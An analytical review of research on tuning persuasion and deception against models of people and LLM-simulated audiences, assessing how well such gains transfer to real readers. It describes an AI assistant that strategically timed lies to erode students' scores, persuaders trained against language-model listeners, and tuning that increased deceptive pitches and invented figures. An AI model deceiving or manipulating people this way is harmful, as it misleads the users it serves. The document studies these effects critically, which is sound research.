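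For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it decided in each round whether to lie. A lie helps an attacker immediately but reduces trust, so choosing when to lie required predicting how the students would react. When the assistant lied, it supported the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong in that round. The tactic was closed-loop because each decision depended on how everyone had performed in earlier rounds.

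One version of the assistant used a psychological model that predicts trust from the balance of a teammate's successes and failures. The other used a neural network trained on how earlier teams had divided their points. Only the network-based version did statistically significant harm compared with the opening rounds (p < 0.01).

The network-based assistant did more harm, and its model had predicted the division of points more accurately. The difference in harm could reflect the model of trust, but also how each assistant planned and what it optimised. The psychological version planned to the end of the game to maximise the harm from the assistant's presence, with an extra penalty to control its mix of right and wrong answers. The network-based version planned five rounds ahead to minimise the team's score. With 12 teams, a p-value of 0.12 is weak evidence that the psychological version was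 harmless.

The fall from the opening rounds is also weak evidence of clever timing. If a team gives the assistant a quarter of its points and the assistant's accuracy drops from 75% to 25%, the team loses an eighth of its possible score, even if the assistant lies at random moments. A comparison with an assistant that lied equally often, but at random, would have shown how much of the harm came from timing.

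Students learned to distrust the network-based assistant and gave its answers fewer points as the game went on, but according to the researchers, this happened only after it had done significant damage. The students did not learn to rely more on their best teammate or less on their worst, possibly because their abilities were too similar to tell apart.

### From games to conversation

These experiments are strong evidence that tactics tuned on a model of people can do more than exploit the model's mistakes. Tactics from fitted models moved real people in the intended direction in all three of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, in Li and Yin's experiments and in the network-based half of *Learning to Lie*. How far this applies to conversation depends on which features of the games let the tactics work.

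The two-option task has about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, yet data from a few hundred people were enough to find good ones, so the number of possible inputs is probably not the main obstacle. Every game consists of the same few events, a choice of one side or the other with or without a reward, so a network can learn from one schedule how people will react to another. Conversations don't consist of the same few events, so records of how people react to claims about headphones may not help much to predict how they react to claims about a pension. The networks fitted to the reward games also can't process sentences.

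As in the vision experiments, players in the two-option task had no prior knowledge or outside evidence, so the same influence may be weaker elsewhere. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for their rule. They contrast it with an analysis of many studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. That analysis found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. The interventions differ too much for the gap to measure how much of an effect is lost outside the laboratory, but it is a good reason not to assume that a 20-point shift in a game predicts a similar shift in a shop.

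The experiments also gave faster and clearer feedback than real tasks often do. The reward programs saw each choice immediately, and the lying assistant knew after each round who had been right. *Learning to Lie* notes that outcomes in real tasks are often delayed or ambiguous, and suggests that this makes its attack largely ineffective in the real world. A chatbot can read a person's replies, but a polite reply doesn't show whether the person believed the last claim.

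The most direct application may be in mobile games and shopping apps rather than conversation. An app can decide when each user gets a reward, record the response within seconds and collect data from millions of people doing the same thing. This is very close to the two-option task, with one important difference. The players in the experiments had agreed to complete a fixed number of trials for pay, while an app's users can leave. A model trained only on those players would not predict when users will leave.

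Some findings about trust may apply beyond these games. The profit-seeking partner and the lying assistant both had to decide when to use up the trust they had earned, and a dishonest adviser faces the same decision in conversation. A model of how trust rises and falls could therefore help even someone who can't predict the effect of a particular sentence. But the games measured trust in units or points over 10 to 25 rounds. A person deciding whether to trust an adviser over several months will have other evidence and more time to think.

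## Do language models yield to the same appeals as people?

A seller who asks a language model to play a customer usually has no records like those from the reward games, and has to assume that the model learned from its training text what people find convincing. Several researchers have tested this assumption by giving people and models the same appeals. Most of these tests used untuned appeals, so the results show how well the models stand in for people before anyone searches for appeals that exploit the models' mistakes.

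### Right on average, wrong about the winner

A simulated audience can match real readers on average and still be useless for tuning a message. Suppose three pitches for headphones would convince 40%, 44% and 48% of real shoppers. A simulation that predicts 48%, 44% and 40% gets the average exactly right but ranks the worst pitch first. Another that predicts 60%, 70% and 80% ranks the pitches correctly, even though its average is 26 points too high and it exaggerates the differences between pitches two and a half times.

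The first simulation gets the direction of effects wrong, giving higher scores to changes that lose customers. The second gets the size of effects wrong, which lowers the transfer ratio but doesn't change which candidate scores highest. Tuning depends on how the model ranks the candidates, so comparing only average responses can't show whether a model is good enough to tune on.

### Artificial participants moved much further

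Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried to persuade three groups to care more about the environment. The first was 1,200 American adults, of whom 1,129 remained after exclusions. For the second, a language model simulated participants with the real participants' traits. The third was 1,200 synthetic participants with invented profiles.

Each participant either read a short text or chatted with a language model for five rounds, and some of the chats began with personal questions. Each appeal used one of four strategies: asking people to imagine their future selves, appealing to moral duty, suggesting concrete actions, or leaving the approach to the language model.

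On a questionnaire about sustainable consumption, rescaled from 0 to 100, real people's scores rose by 1.7 points, the simulated participants' by 13.9 and the synthetic participants' by 24.6. Using real people's traits therefore made the simulation more realistic, but the simulated participants' scores still rose about eight times as much as those of the people they copied. Intentions to act showed a similar pattern, rising by 0.7, 10.7 and 18.7 points respectively.

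The participants also reported how much single-use plastic they had used. A short chat can't change past behaviour, and real people's answers stayed almost the same, but the artificial participants changed theirs by 17 to 21 points. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models were giving the socially desirable answer. If so, a pitch could score well just by making it obvious which answer its writer wants, and a search would quickly find such pitches.

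These are mostly errors of size. To look for errors of direction, the researchers correlated the synthetic participants' average results for the four strategies with real people's. Several correlations were strongly negative, including −0.97 for the change in self-reported behaviour and −0.91 for support for climate policies after the intervention. Taken at face value, this means the synthetic participants ranked the strategies in nearly the reverse order on these measures.

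But each correlation rests on only four data points, one per strategy, and only the first correlation was statistically significant. The strategies also had such similar effects on real people that their order may be mostly noise. The study is good evidence that language models can exaggerate persuasion, but it shows very little about whether they can rank messages by persuasiveness.

Doudkin and colleagues first tried seven strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that worked best. These four barely moved real people. That could mean that effects on synthetic participants don't transfer to people, or that no short conversation can change people's environmental attitudes much. Testing the three rejected strategies on people as well would have shown whether the four selected ones worked any better.

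### Which arguments change a mind

The forum r/ChangeMyView, where the Zurich experiment took place, provides better evidence about ranking because its members award deltas to replies that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best.

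The models varied widely in how often they accepted the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80%, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 33%. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, its acceptance rate fell to about 20%. A seller could tolerate this kind of error by using the same model and prompt for every pitch. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, which is more worrying because checking a pitch on a second model would miss many of the first one's mistakes.

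The researchers also estimated which features of a reply were associated with success. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with higher odds of success, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models | What a search on the models would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 | Longer replies |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 | Adding links |
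| Words that don't appear in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 | Repeating the poster's own words |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) | Nothing in particular |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just short of significance) | 1.05 | Adding lists |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 | Avoiding "we" and "our" |

The models differed most clearly from people in favoring the opposite kind of reply when it came to new material. People were more often persuaded by replies that raised points the post hadn't mentioned, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to it. A search for persuasive text using these models would therefore favor rephrasing what the reader already thinks, and would discard drafts with new arguments that might have worked.

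The paper describes the models as more responsive to formatting than people are, but the estimated effects on the two are almost identical and differ only in statistical significance. A tuner who added bullet points because the models responded to them would probably make a small but real improvement. Avoiding "we" would probably make little difference to people.

Another language model sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of people but only 24% of the models on average. A search would therefore tend to remove emotional appeals that work on people. However, only about 60 replies (1%) relied on emotion alone, so the true figure for people could plausibly be from 29% to 54%.

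The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience, at least when a reply combined them with other appeals. Replies that used all three kinds of appeal persuaded 57% of people and 66% of the models. Part of this gap may arise because some models accept most replies of any kind.

A search that rewards credentials is a particular concern because a language model has no career or personal history and would have to invent them, as models did in some replies in the Zurich experiment. The pitches would become more dishonest, and they would gain less persuasive power than the simulation predicted. An error in the simulation can therefore increase deception even when it doesn't help the seller.

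None of this shows what would happen if someone changed only one feature of a reply. Long replies with links may persuade people because their authors know more about the subject. The labels also miss some successes, since a poster may change their mind later in the discussion without giving a delta to the first reply.

### Customers who rarely lose patience

A tuned conversation also depends on how the simulated person behaves during it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. Each played a customer who wanted, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase, and all dealt with the same AI assistant. The tasks did not involve persuasion, but a sales chatbot would meet many of the same reactions.

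The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the relevant information at once and rarely complained when the assistant made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with almost half of GPT-4o's. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

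Simulators also tended to rate the assistant higher than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the same conversations as the human participants. On scales with three to five options, it scored the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher, but it rated task completion slightly lower.

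Generous ratings matter for tuning mainly because some tactics annoy people much more than others. A real shopper may put up with one reminder that the sale ends tonight but leave after the fourth. If a simulated shopper never gets annoyed, the search isn't penalized for extra reminders and would probably produce messages that are far too pushy.

Zhou and colleagues scored simulated customers from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, task outcomes and ratings matched those of real people. Separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its score, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In a small test, instructions based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

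Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models do not always simulate people more realistically. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, they compared 24 simulators with people who had used a chatbot for coding or writing. Larger models were consistently more realistic in only two of the model families, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more realistic than a 70-billion-parameter one.

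The two studies got different results for HumanLM, a small model trained to imitate people. In one, it was among the most realistic simulators of people asking for help with code, matching the best commercial models, but it scored only 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' study. The studies measured realism differently, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a seller can't assume that a simulator that does well on one task will do well on another.

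*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two ways of adapting an AI system's summaries to a user's taste. In the simulation, both methods quickly beat summaries that weren't adapted. With real people, only one method produced summaries that needed less editing as the user went on. This is weak evidence that simulated and real users respond differently, because the experiment had just 30 people, and those in the successful group mostly seemed to be deleting sentences with little rewriting.

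### Accuracy across experiments and between drafts

Language models seem to do much better at predicting the results of whole experiments. Hewitt and co-workers reported in 2024 that a language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the effects measured in 70 survey experiments. If that figure applied to the seller's drafts, about 72% of the gain in simulation would carry over to real people.

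In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate 19,447 participants in 45 published marketing studies. The model received the original text and images and answered the original questions. Its answers reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects. The lead researcher works for Viewpoints AI, which has an interest in the method, and the model's training data may have included some of the published results.

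The personas did much worse on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a discount might attract new customers but put off loyal ones. Including the 22 interactions lowers the overall success rate to 68%, which implies that the personas reproduced only six or seven of them. A seller needs to predict these effects correctly to match pitches to different kinds of shopper.

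Even a very high correlation across experiments doesn't show that a model can rank similar drafts. One experiment may compare a message about vaccines with no message, while another changes the name on a job application. Their effects can differ widely, and a model can get many of them roughly right from general knowledge. The seller's drafts all advertise the same headphones, so their effects differ much less.

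The earlier model treats a score as the real effect plus an independent error, so the correlation falls when the real effects vary less and the errors stay the same. If the real effects across experiments have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a correlation of 0.85 means the errors have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If the real effects of the seller's drafts have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the errors stay the same size, the correlation across drafts falls to about 0.31.

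The errors might shrink too. If the model overrates every pitch for headphones by the same amount, that error doesn't change their order. If nine-tenths of the error variance is shared, the correlation between drafts is about 0.71. The figure of 0.85 is compatible with either result, and with much worse ones if the model's bias affects some drafts more than others. Researchers have to test the model on similar messages to find out.

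### Models trained on real clicks

News sites have run many tests that show different readers different headlines for the same article. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They asked language models to predict which of two headlines got more clicks, and compared their predictions with those of models trained on the results of earlier tests.

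Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model, picked the right headline in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs when simply asked which one it would click. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, picked correctly in 72.1%. Further training on real clicks raised Qwen3's accuracy to 86.5%. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, so the right data mattered much more than size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 71.2% when shown ten similar pairs with their answers.

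In one pair, 1.20% of readers clicked on a headline about a woman who says a superhero has a mental illness, while 0.27% clicked on one that named Batman and ended with "What gives?" Both untrained models chose the Batman headline, while the trained model chose correctly. Jung and An picked this pair because both untrained models got it wrong, but it illustrates a wider error. Headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks, yet the untrained Qwen model favoured them. Opus predicted the right direction but underestimated the effect by more than half.

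The untrained Qwen model gets the direction of the effect of question marks wrong, and a search can very easily add or remove them. A publisher who tuned headlines on that model would add question marks and lose readers. Tuning on Opus would avoid that particular mistake.

For comparison with the earlier examples, it helps to convert these accuracies into correlations. If the scores and click rates follow bell curves and the pairs are chosen at random, then

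share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

By this formula, 53.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, 72.1% to 0.64 and 86.5% to 0.91. These figures are too optimistic because Jung and An used the pair with the clearest difference in clicks from each experiment, and ordinary pairs would be harder to rank. The trained model picked the most-clicked headline from a full set, which averaged about four headlines, 46.1% of the time. Some of its misses are probably due to chance in the click counts, since several headlines in a set may be almost equally good.

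Jung and An work for the company Sigmine, and their headlines come from one publisher over about two years. But they cite a similar result from Singh and co-workers, who used pairs of tweets from the same brand. GPT-4o picked the tweet with more likes 60% to 62% of the time, while a smaller model trained on like counts was right 76% to 81% of the time.

Training on behaviour doesn't always help this much. When Jung and An predicted which news stories people would click, giving an untrained model the reader's history worked about as well as training. None of their text-only methods predicted how long people watched short videos much better than chance. A seller needs plenty of data on the right behaviour, and the text has to influence that behaviour.

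People also wrote all the Upworthy headlines. Nobody searched thousands of new headlines for the ones the trained model scored highest, so the 86.5% doesn't show how well the model would perform on headlines selected that way. A click shows that a headline attracted someone's attention, not that they believed it. A model trained on clicks could be very useful for writing misleading headlines but poor at predicting whether they mislead anyone.

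### Adding an equation for belief

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated people more realistic by telling a language model how to change its mind. They used equations from psychology and economics that describe common departures from ideal reasoning. In one of them, known as Grether's model, belief after seeing new evidence follows

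new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. An ideal reasoner has α and β equal to 1. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that the headphones have a good battery, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a review that is six times as likely if the battery is good as if it is bad. An ideal reasoner would raise the 20% to 60%. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the shopper underreacts to the review and reaches only 38%. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, the shopper gives too little weight to their earlier doubts and reaches 75%.

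Cheng and colleagues tested the method on records of 56,623 criminal cases at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They estimated α and β from the verdicts in each court session, then put the equation and those values into the prompt. The stronger language models matched the real verdicts more often with this prompt than when asked to play a judge with a given persona, by roughly 5% to 9%. Some of that improvement may come from the information about each session's verdicts, which a simpler method might also have used.

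They also trained persuaders on simulated people who followed a variety of these equations. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than ones trained only on ideal reasoners, and the improvement held when GPT-5-mini played the person they had to convince. But every listener was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the persuaders more convincing.

Grether's equation can correct for simulated people who are too easily persuaded, but it is less useful for ranking pitches. As long as β is above zero, stronger evidence produces a larger change in belief, so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the effect of every pitch without changing their ranking. The equation also doesn't predict how strong a given sentence will seem to a reader. That estimate still comes from the language model, along with any bias it has towards credentials or question marks.

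Such equations could still help someone choose the order in which to present evidence, or predict how different kinds of people will respond to it. When Cheng and colleagues gave language models the most incriminating evidence first, the models convicted more often than when it came last. A search could exploit that, but whether it worked on people would depend on whether they give as much weight to what they hear first as the models do.

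## Does text tuned on language-model audiences win over real readers?

A model that predicts clicks on existing headlines may still be a poor guide for training a writer to score well with it. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences, then asked human shoppers to choose between pitches that one of the models wrote before and after training.

### Training on choices and comments

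The two models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each had about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were trained on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and a different 1,024 for testing. Their instructions were to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source.

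GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all 20 members of the audience, each with a short biography. The two biographies El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. Each audience member read two versions of a text, commented on them and picked one.

El and Zou compared two ways of training the model on the simulated audience's feedback. In the simpler one, they kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce texts like it. The other method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which may reveal which sentence made a pitch win as well as which pitch won. El and Zou acknowledge that the model may just pick up the style of GPT-4o-mini this way, and that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own writing.

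El and Zou then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the sales pitches for deceptive selling. They also used it to check the campaign statements and posts for numbers that weren't in the source, which they count as disinformation. The table shows the results for the method that used comments.

| Task | Model | Simulated choices won against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
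|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number of flagged posts rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. But Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while containing fewer invented numbers, so winning votes doesn't always require more falsehood.

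GPT-4o also checked the campaign statements for populist language and the posts for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Five measures, two models and two training methods gave 20 comparisons, and the rate of problems rose in 18. The two exceptions were for Llama on social media, where the rate of invented numbers fell with both training methods.

The pattern was weaker when El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles listing only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Simulated gains were mostly larger, but 7 of the 20 rates fell. Deceptive selling and populist language still rose every time, while invented numbers in campaign statements were unchanged on average. Sellers who tune on different simulated audiences may therefore end up with different amounts of dishonest text, even if they all win more simulated votes.

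The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training methods and models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on votes alone and the second from Llama trained on comments as well. With the first method, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

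The rise of 14.0% is also tiny in absolute terms. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times. In two of the checks, it flagged 26 pitches out of 1,024 from the untrained model and 26 from the trained one. In the other, it flagged 18 and 28, which accounts for the whole increase. The evidence that training made Llama's sales pitches more deceptive is therefore weak, and these are the pitches El and Zou showed to people.

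### What 925 human choices show

The human test used 49 products. For each one, participants read a description by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained on comments, in random order, and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

The simulated audience had chosen the trained model 55.9% of the time. Both comparisons set the trained model against the untrained one, so the baseline is 50%. People exceeded it by 6.2 points and the simulated audience by 5.9, a transfer ratio of about 1.05. If all 925 choices were independent, the true figure for people would plausibly lie between 53% and 59%, and the ratio between roughly 0.5 and 1.6.

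The choices were not independent, though. El and Zou recruited two groups of 20 people, gave each group about half the products, and dropped one person from each group for failing an attention check. The 925 choices therefore came from 38 people, with about 19 choices for each product. If one description of a phone charger is clearly better than the other, most of those 19 people will pick it, so their answers provide much less information than 19 answers about different products.

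Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of choices per product and c is the fraction of the variation in choices that comes from differences between products. Suppose the trained model's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between products, so that it often falls to 40% or reaches 72%. Then c is about 0.1 and the variance is 2.8 times as large. The interval widens to about 51% to 62%, and the transfer ratio could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would just reach 50%, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

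El and Zou don't report how much the products differed, but variation of that size seems quite possible. Choices by the same person are also related, since someone who likes short descriptions will keep choosing them, and this adds uncertainty. The best estimate is still that most of the gain carried over, but the data can't distinguish a ratio of 1 from a ratio of a half, and they only narrowly rule out 0 after adjusting for the repeated products.

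The two audiences also answered different questions. The simulated customers were told that they had come across two products and would buy one, while the people knew that both texts described the same product. A simulated customer who reads that one case is made of silicone has reason to think it is a different and perhaps better case, but a person comparing two descriptions of one case may focus more on the writing. The simulated figure also comes from the full test set, and a fairer ratio would use the simulated votes on the same 49 products.

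A ratio near 1 is surprising, because language models usually exaggerate effects and a winning pitch usually owes part of its lead to error. The ratio may be this close to 1 because El and Zou trained a model to write pitches instead of picking a single winning pitch. A lucky phrase that wins votes for one product is little use for the next, and they measured the gain on products the model had not seen in training. Only mistakes that GPT-4o-mini makes repeatedly could inflate that gain. The search was also limited, since it used the better of two drafts and went through the training data once. A longer search might have found errors that this one missed.

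The experiment also lacks controls that would show whether the simulated characters mattered, such as a second copy of Llama trained on an unrelated scorer's choices, or the untrained model asked to write a more exciting pitch.

El and Zou tested only one model and one task with people. Qwen's simulated gain in sales was about half a percentage point, so measuring how much of it carried over to real readers would take more than 70,000 choices. The gains in elections and social media were large enough to test, and the increases in false numbers were clearer in those two tasks, but El and Zou did not show those texts to people.

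### Did false claims win the votes?

People preferred the descriptions Llama wrote after it was tuned on a simulated audience, but a rise in deception probably doesn't explain most of that preference. GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of the tuned model's descriptions as deceptive, up from 2.28% before tuning. If those rates held in the human test, the increase would have added a flagged description from the tuned model to about 3 of the 925 choices. The tuned model won about 57 more choices than an even split would have given it.

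At a rate of 2.60%, about one of the trained model's 49 descriptions would be flagged. Even if all 19 people who read that description chose it, removing their votes would still leave the trained model with 501 of 906 choices, or 55.3%.

GPT-4o may have missed some false claims. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but that sample is too small to give a good estimate of how many deceptive pitches were among the roughly 97% it passed. A false claim can raise the trained model's share for one product from 50% to 100% at most. For false claims alone to produce an average gain of 6.2 points, at least one description in eight would have to contain one, even if it persuaded every reader. GPT-4o would then have missed nearly four out of five of those descriptions.

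Exaggeration too mild to count as deception could explain more of the gain. When the description of a watch case did not mention its material, the model trained only on votes wrote that the case was made of "high-quality materials", and the model trained on comments wrote that it was silicone. The silicone claim could mislead a buyer about a fact, while the vaguer one is ordinary advertising that many readers will discount. The participants' choices don't show whether they believed an exaggeration or just liked the sentence.

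The human test is therefore evidence, in one setting, that preference transfers to real readers, but it doesn't settle whether deception does. The tuned pitches could still do harm. At these rates, a company that trains on simulated votes and publishes a million pitches would publish about 3,000 more deceptive ones, even if they sold no better than the honest ones.

### Rewriting lies for people or for machines

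*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) comes closer to measuring deception, and it includes the comparison with an unrelated judge that El and Zou lacked. The experiment used 243 true stories about something that had happened to the writer and 262 false ones, whose writers had seen only a short summary of someone else's experience and made up the rest.

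In the main comparison, GPT-4o rewrote every false story twice. One version was for human readers, and GPT-4o was told they would treat detail as a sign of truth. The other was for a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. For this version, GPT-4o received the ten word stems the classifier relied on most, such as "ago" and "recent", and the classifier's estimate of how likely the original story was to be true.

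The researchers then asked 302 people to rate how detailed the stories were, and ran the classifier on the same texts. The table also includes results for the original false stories from an earlier experiment with other participants. The middle column shows the gap between people's ratings of true and false stories, so a figure near zero means the ratings no longer distinguished the two.

| Version of the false stories | Gap in people's ratings (standard deviations) | Accuracy of the classifier |
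|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten for people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten for the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

Each rewrite worked on its intended judge and had almost no effect on the other. Someone who used the classifier as a stand-in for people would have seen its accuracy fall to chance and might have concluded that the stories were now convincing, even though people would have told them apart about as well as before. The transfer ratio would be about zero, despite the tuned stories being readable English. This shows why the stand-in should match the target, though the classifier, a word counter, is a much cruder model of a reader than a simulated audience is.

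An earlier experiment in the same work suggests that better models of language have more in common with people. GPT-4-turbo rewrote the false stories to seem truthful to humans, without advice on how. The word counter's accuracy stayed at 64%, but the accuracy of a classifier built on a language model fell from 78% to 71%. The evidence is weak because the second classifier remained 77% accurate when GPT-4-turbo was told to add details that nobody could check.

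Kleinberg and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write each version of a story once, with no feedback from either judge, whereas a typical attack on a classifier tries thousands of changes. Their experiment shows that knowing the target helps a writer, but not whether repeated tuning on a simulated reader would help further or start to exploit the simulation's errors.

The human ratings were also about detail, so they don't directly show what people believed. People rated detail because, in the earlier experiment, those who rated truthfulness directly could not tell the true original stories from the false ones. After the plain rewrite, they rated false stories as slightly more truthful than true ones, by 6.34 to 5.88 on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who claims that tuning on simulated readers makes deception more effective would need to show that it beats this rewrite, which took a single instruction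 to a general-purpose model and involved no simulated readers.

### Persuaders that also move other language models

Several researchers have trained persuaders against one language model and tested them on others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for debatable claims. The listener, a larger Llama model, rated each claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The persuader's reward increased with the listener's shift towards support.

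The table shows the average movement after three rounds of conversation, for one of the two training methods they tried.

| Listener | Before training (points) | After training (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The gains held on both new listeners, so the persuader had not merely learned the weaknesses of one model. But if these listeners count as targets, the transfer ratio is about 1.9 for Mistral and 0.35 for Qwen. Even the untrained persuader moved Mistral six times as far as it moved the Llama listener, so Mistral was easier to move from the start. The ratio varies so widely among three language models of similar size that there is no obvious way to choose the one that would apply to a person.

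People played only a small part in this work. Forty-five participants read conversation transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. Those transcripts featured a different persuader, DeepSeek-R1, and nobody tried to change the participants' own opinions. A reader may well think it reasonable for a listener to accept an argument without finding that argument convincing.

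In the more recent *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made heavier use of what a simulation allows. They trained a persuader on conversations about health, money, work, education and relationships. After each reply from the simulated listener, their program copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it now felt more open to the proposal. The program recorded the probability of each answer and then deleted the copy. The persuader could therefore learn from every turn instead of waiting for a final decision, and the questions never affected the original conversation.

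The listener used in training, a Qwen model, fully accepted the trained persuader's proposal in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best untrained persuader, Claude Haiku 4.5, achieved 25.8%. In half of those scenarios, the researchers also tested listeners not used in training. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, accepted the trained persuader's proposal 75% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it 45% of the time. The trained persuader beat the untrained ones with both listeners.

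But all the listeners followed the same rules, such as resisting a tactic for good once the persuader had used it more than twice without progress, and becoming more stubborn under pressure. The researchers based these rules on psychological theories and set the details themselves. A persuader that has learned the rules should do well with any language model that follows them, whether or not the rules describe people accurately. The researchers say that transfer to people remains an open question.

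Their work also shows that intermediate signs of success can mislead. When they doubled the weight on the yes-or-no questions, listeners' answers to those questions ended up just as favourable, but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%. The persuader had learned to make listeners more receptive without getting them to agree. A seller who rewards a chatbot for warm replies from simulated customers could likewise get pleasant conversations but few sales.

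Since language models often share the same mistakes, success with several of them is weaker evidence than even a small human test.

### When gains hold on every simulator but not on people

Suh and colleagues' experiment on helpful assistants shows that this can happen, because it tested the same assistants on several simulated users and on people. Besides the role-playing user and the one trained on real messages, the researchers held back a second simulator trained on real messages, which came from conversations in a different period with different chatbots.

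| Simulated user in training | Gain with that simulator (points out of 100) | Gain with the held-back simulator (points out of 100) | People preferring the trained assistant to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 20.0 | 11.9 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real messages | 21.6 | 21.7 | 58.1% |

During training, the two assistants improved by almost the same amount, so the simulated gains gave no sign that one would do better with people. The first assistant also improved with all five simulators, by 12 to 20 points. From these results alone, Suh and colleagues could have reported that its gains were robust across simulated users. But people had no detectable preference for it, although the margin of error allows a true preference rate as high as about 55%.

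One reason may be that the same language models judged every simulated conversation. An assistant that learns to produce what those judges score highly will do well with any simulated user, which is another reason to distrust success across simulators that share a judge.

The held-back simulator still gave a lead of nearly 10 points to the assistant that people later preferred of the two. Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants on several simulated users as a cheap substitute for a human study. That seems reasonable for choosing between candidates if at least one simulator is based on records of human behaviour. The method is much less reliable for predicting whether there will be an effect on people, or how large it will be.

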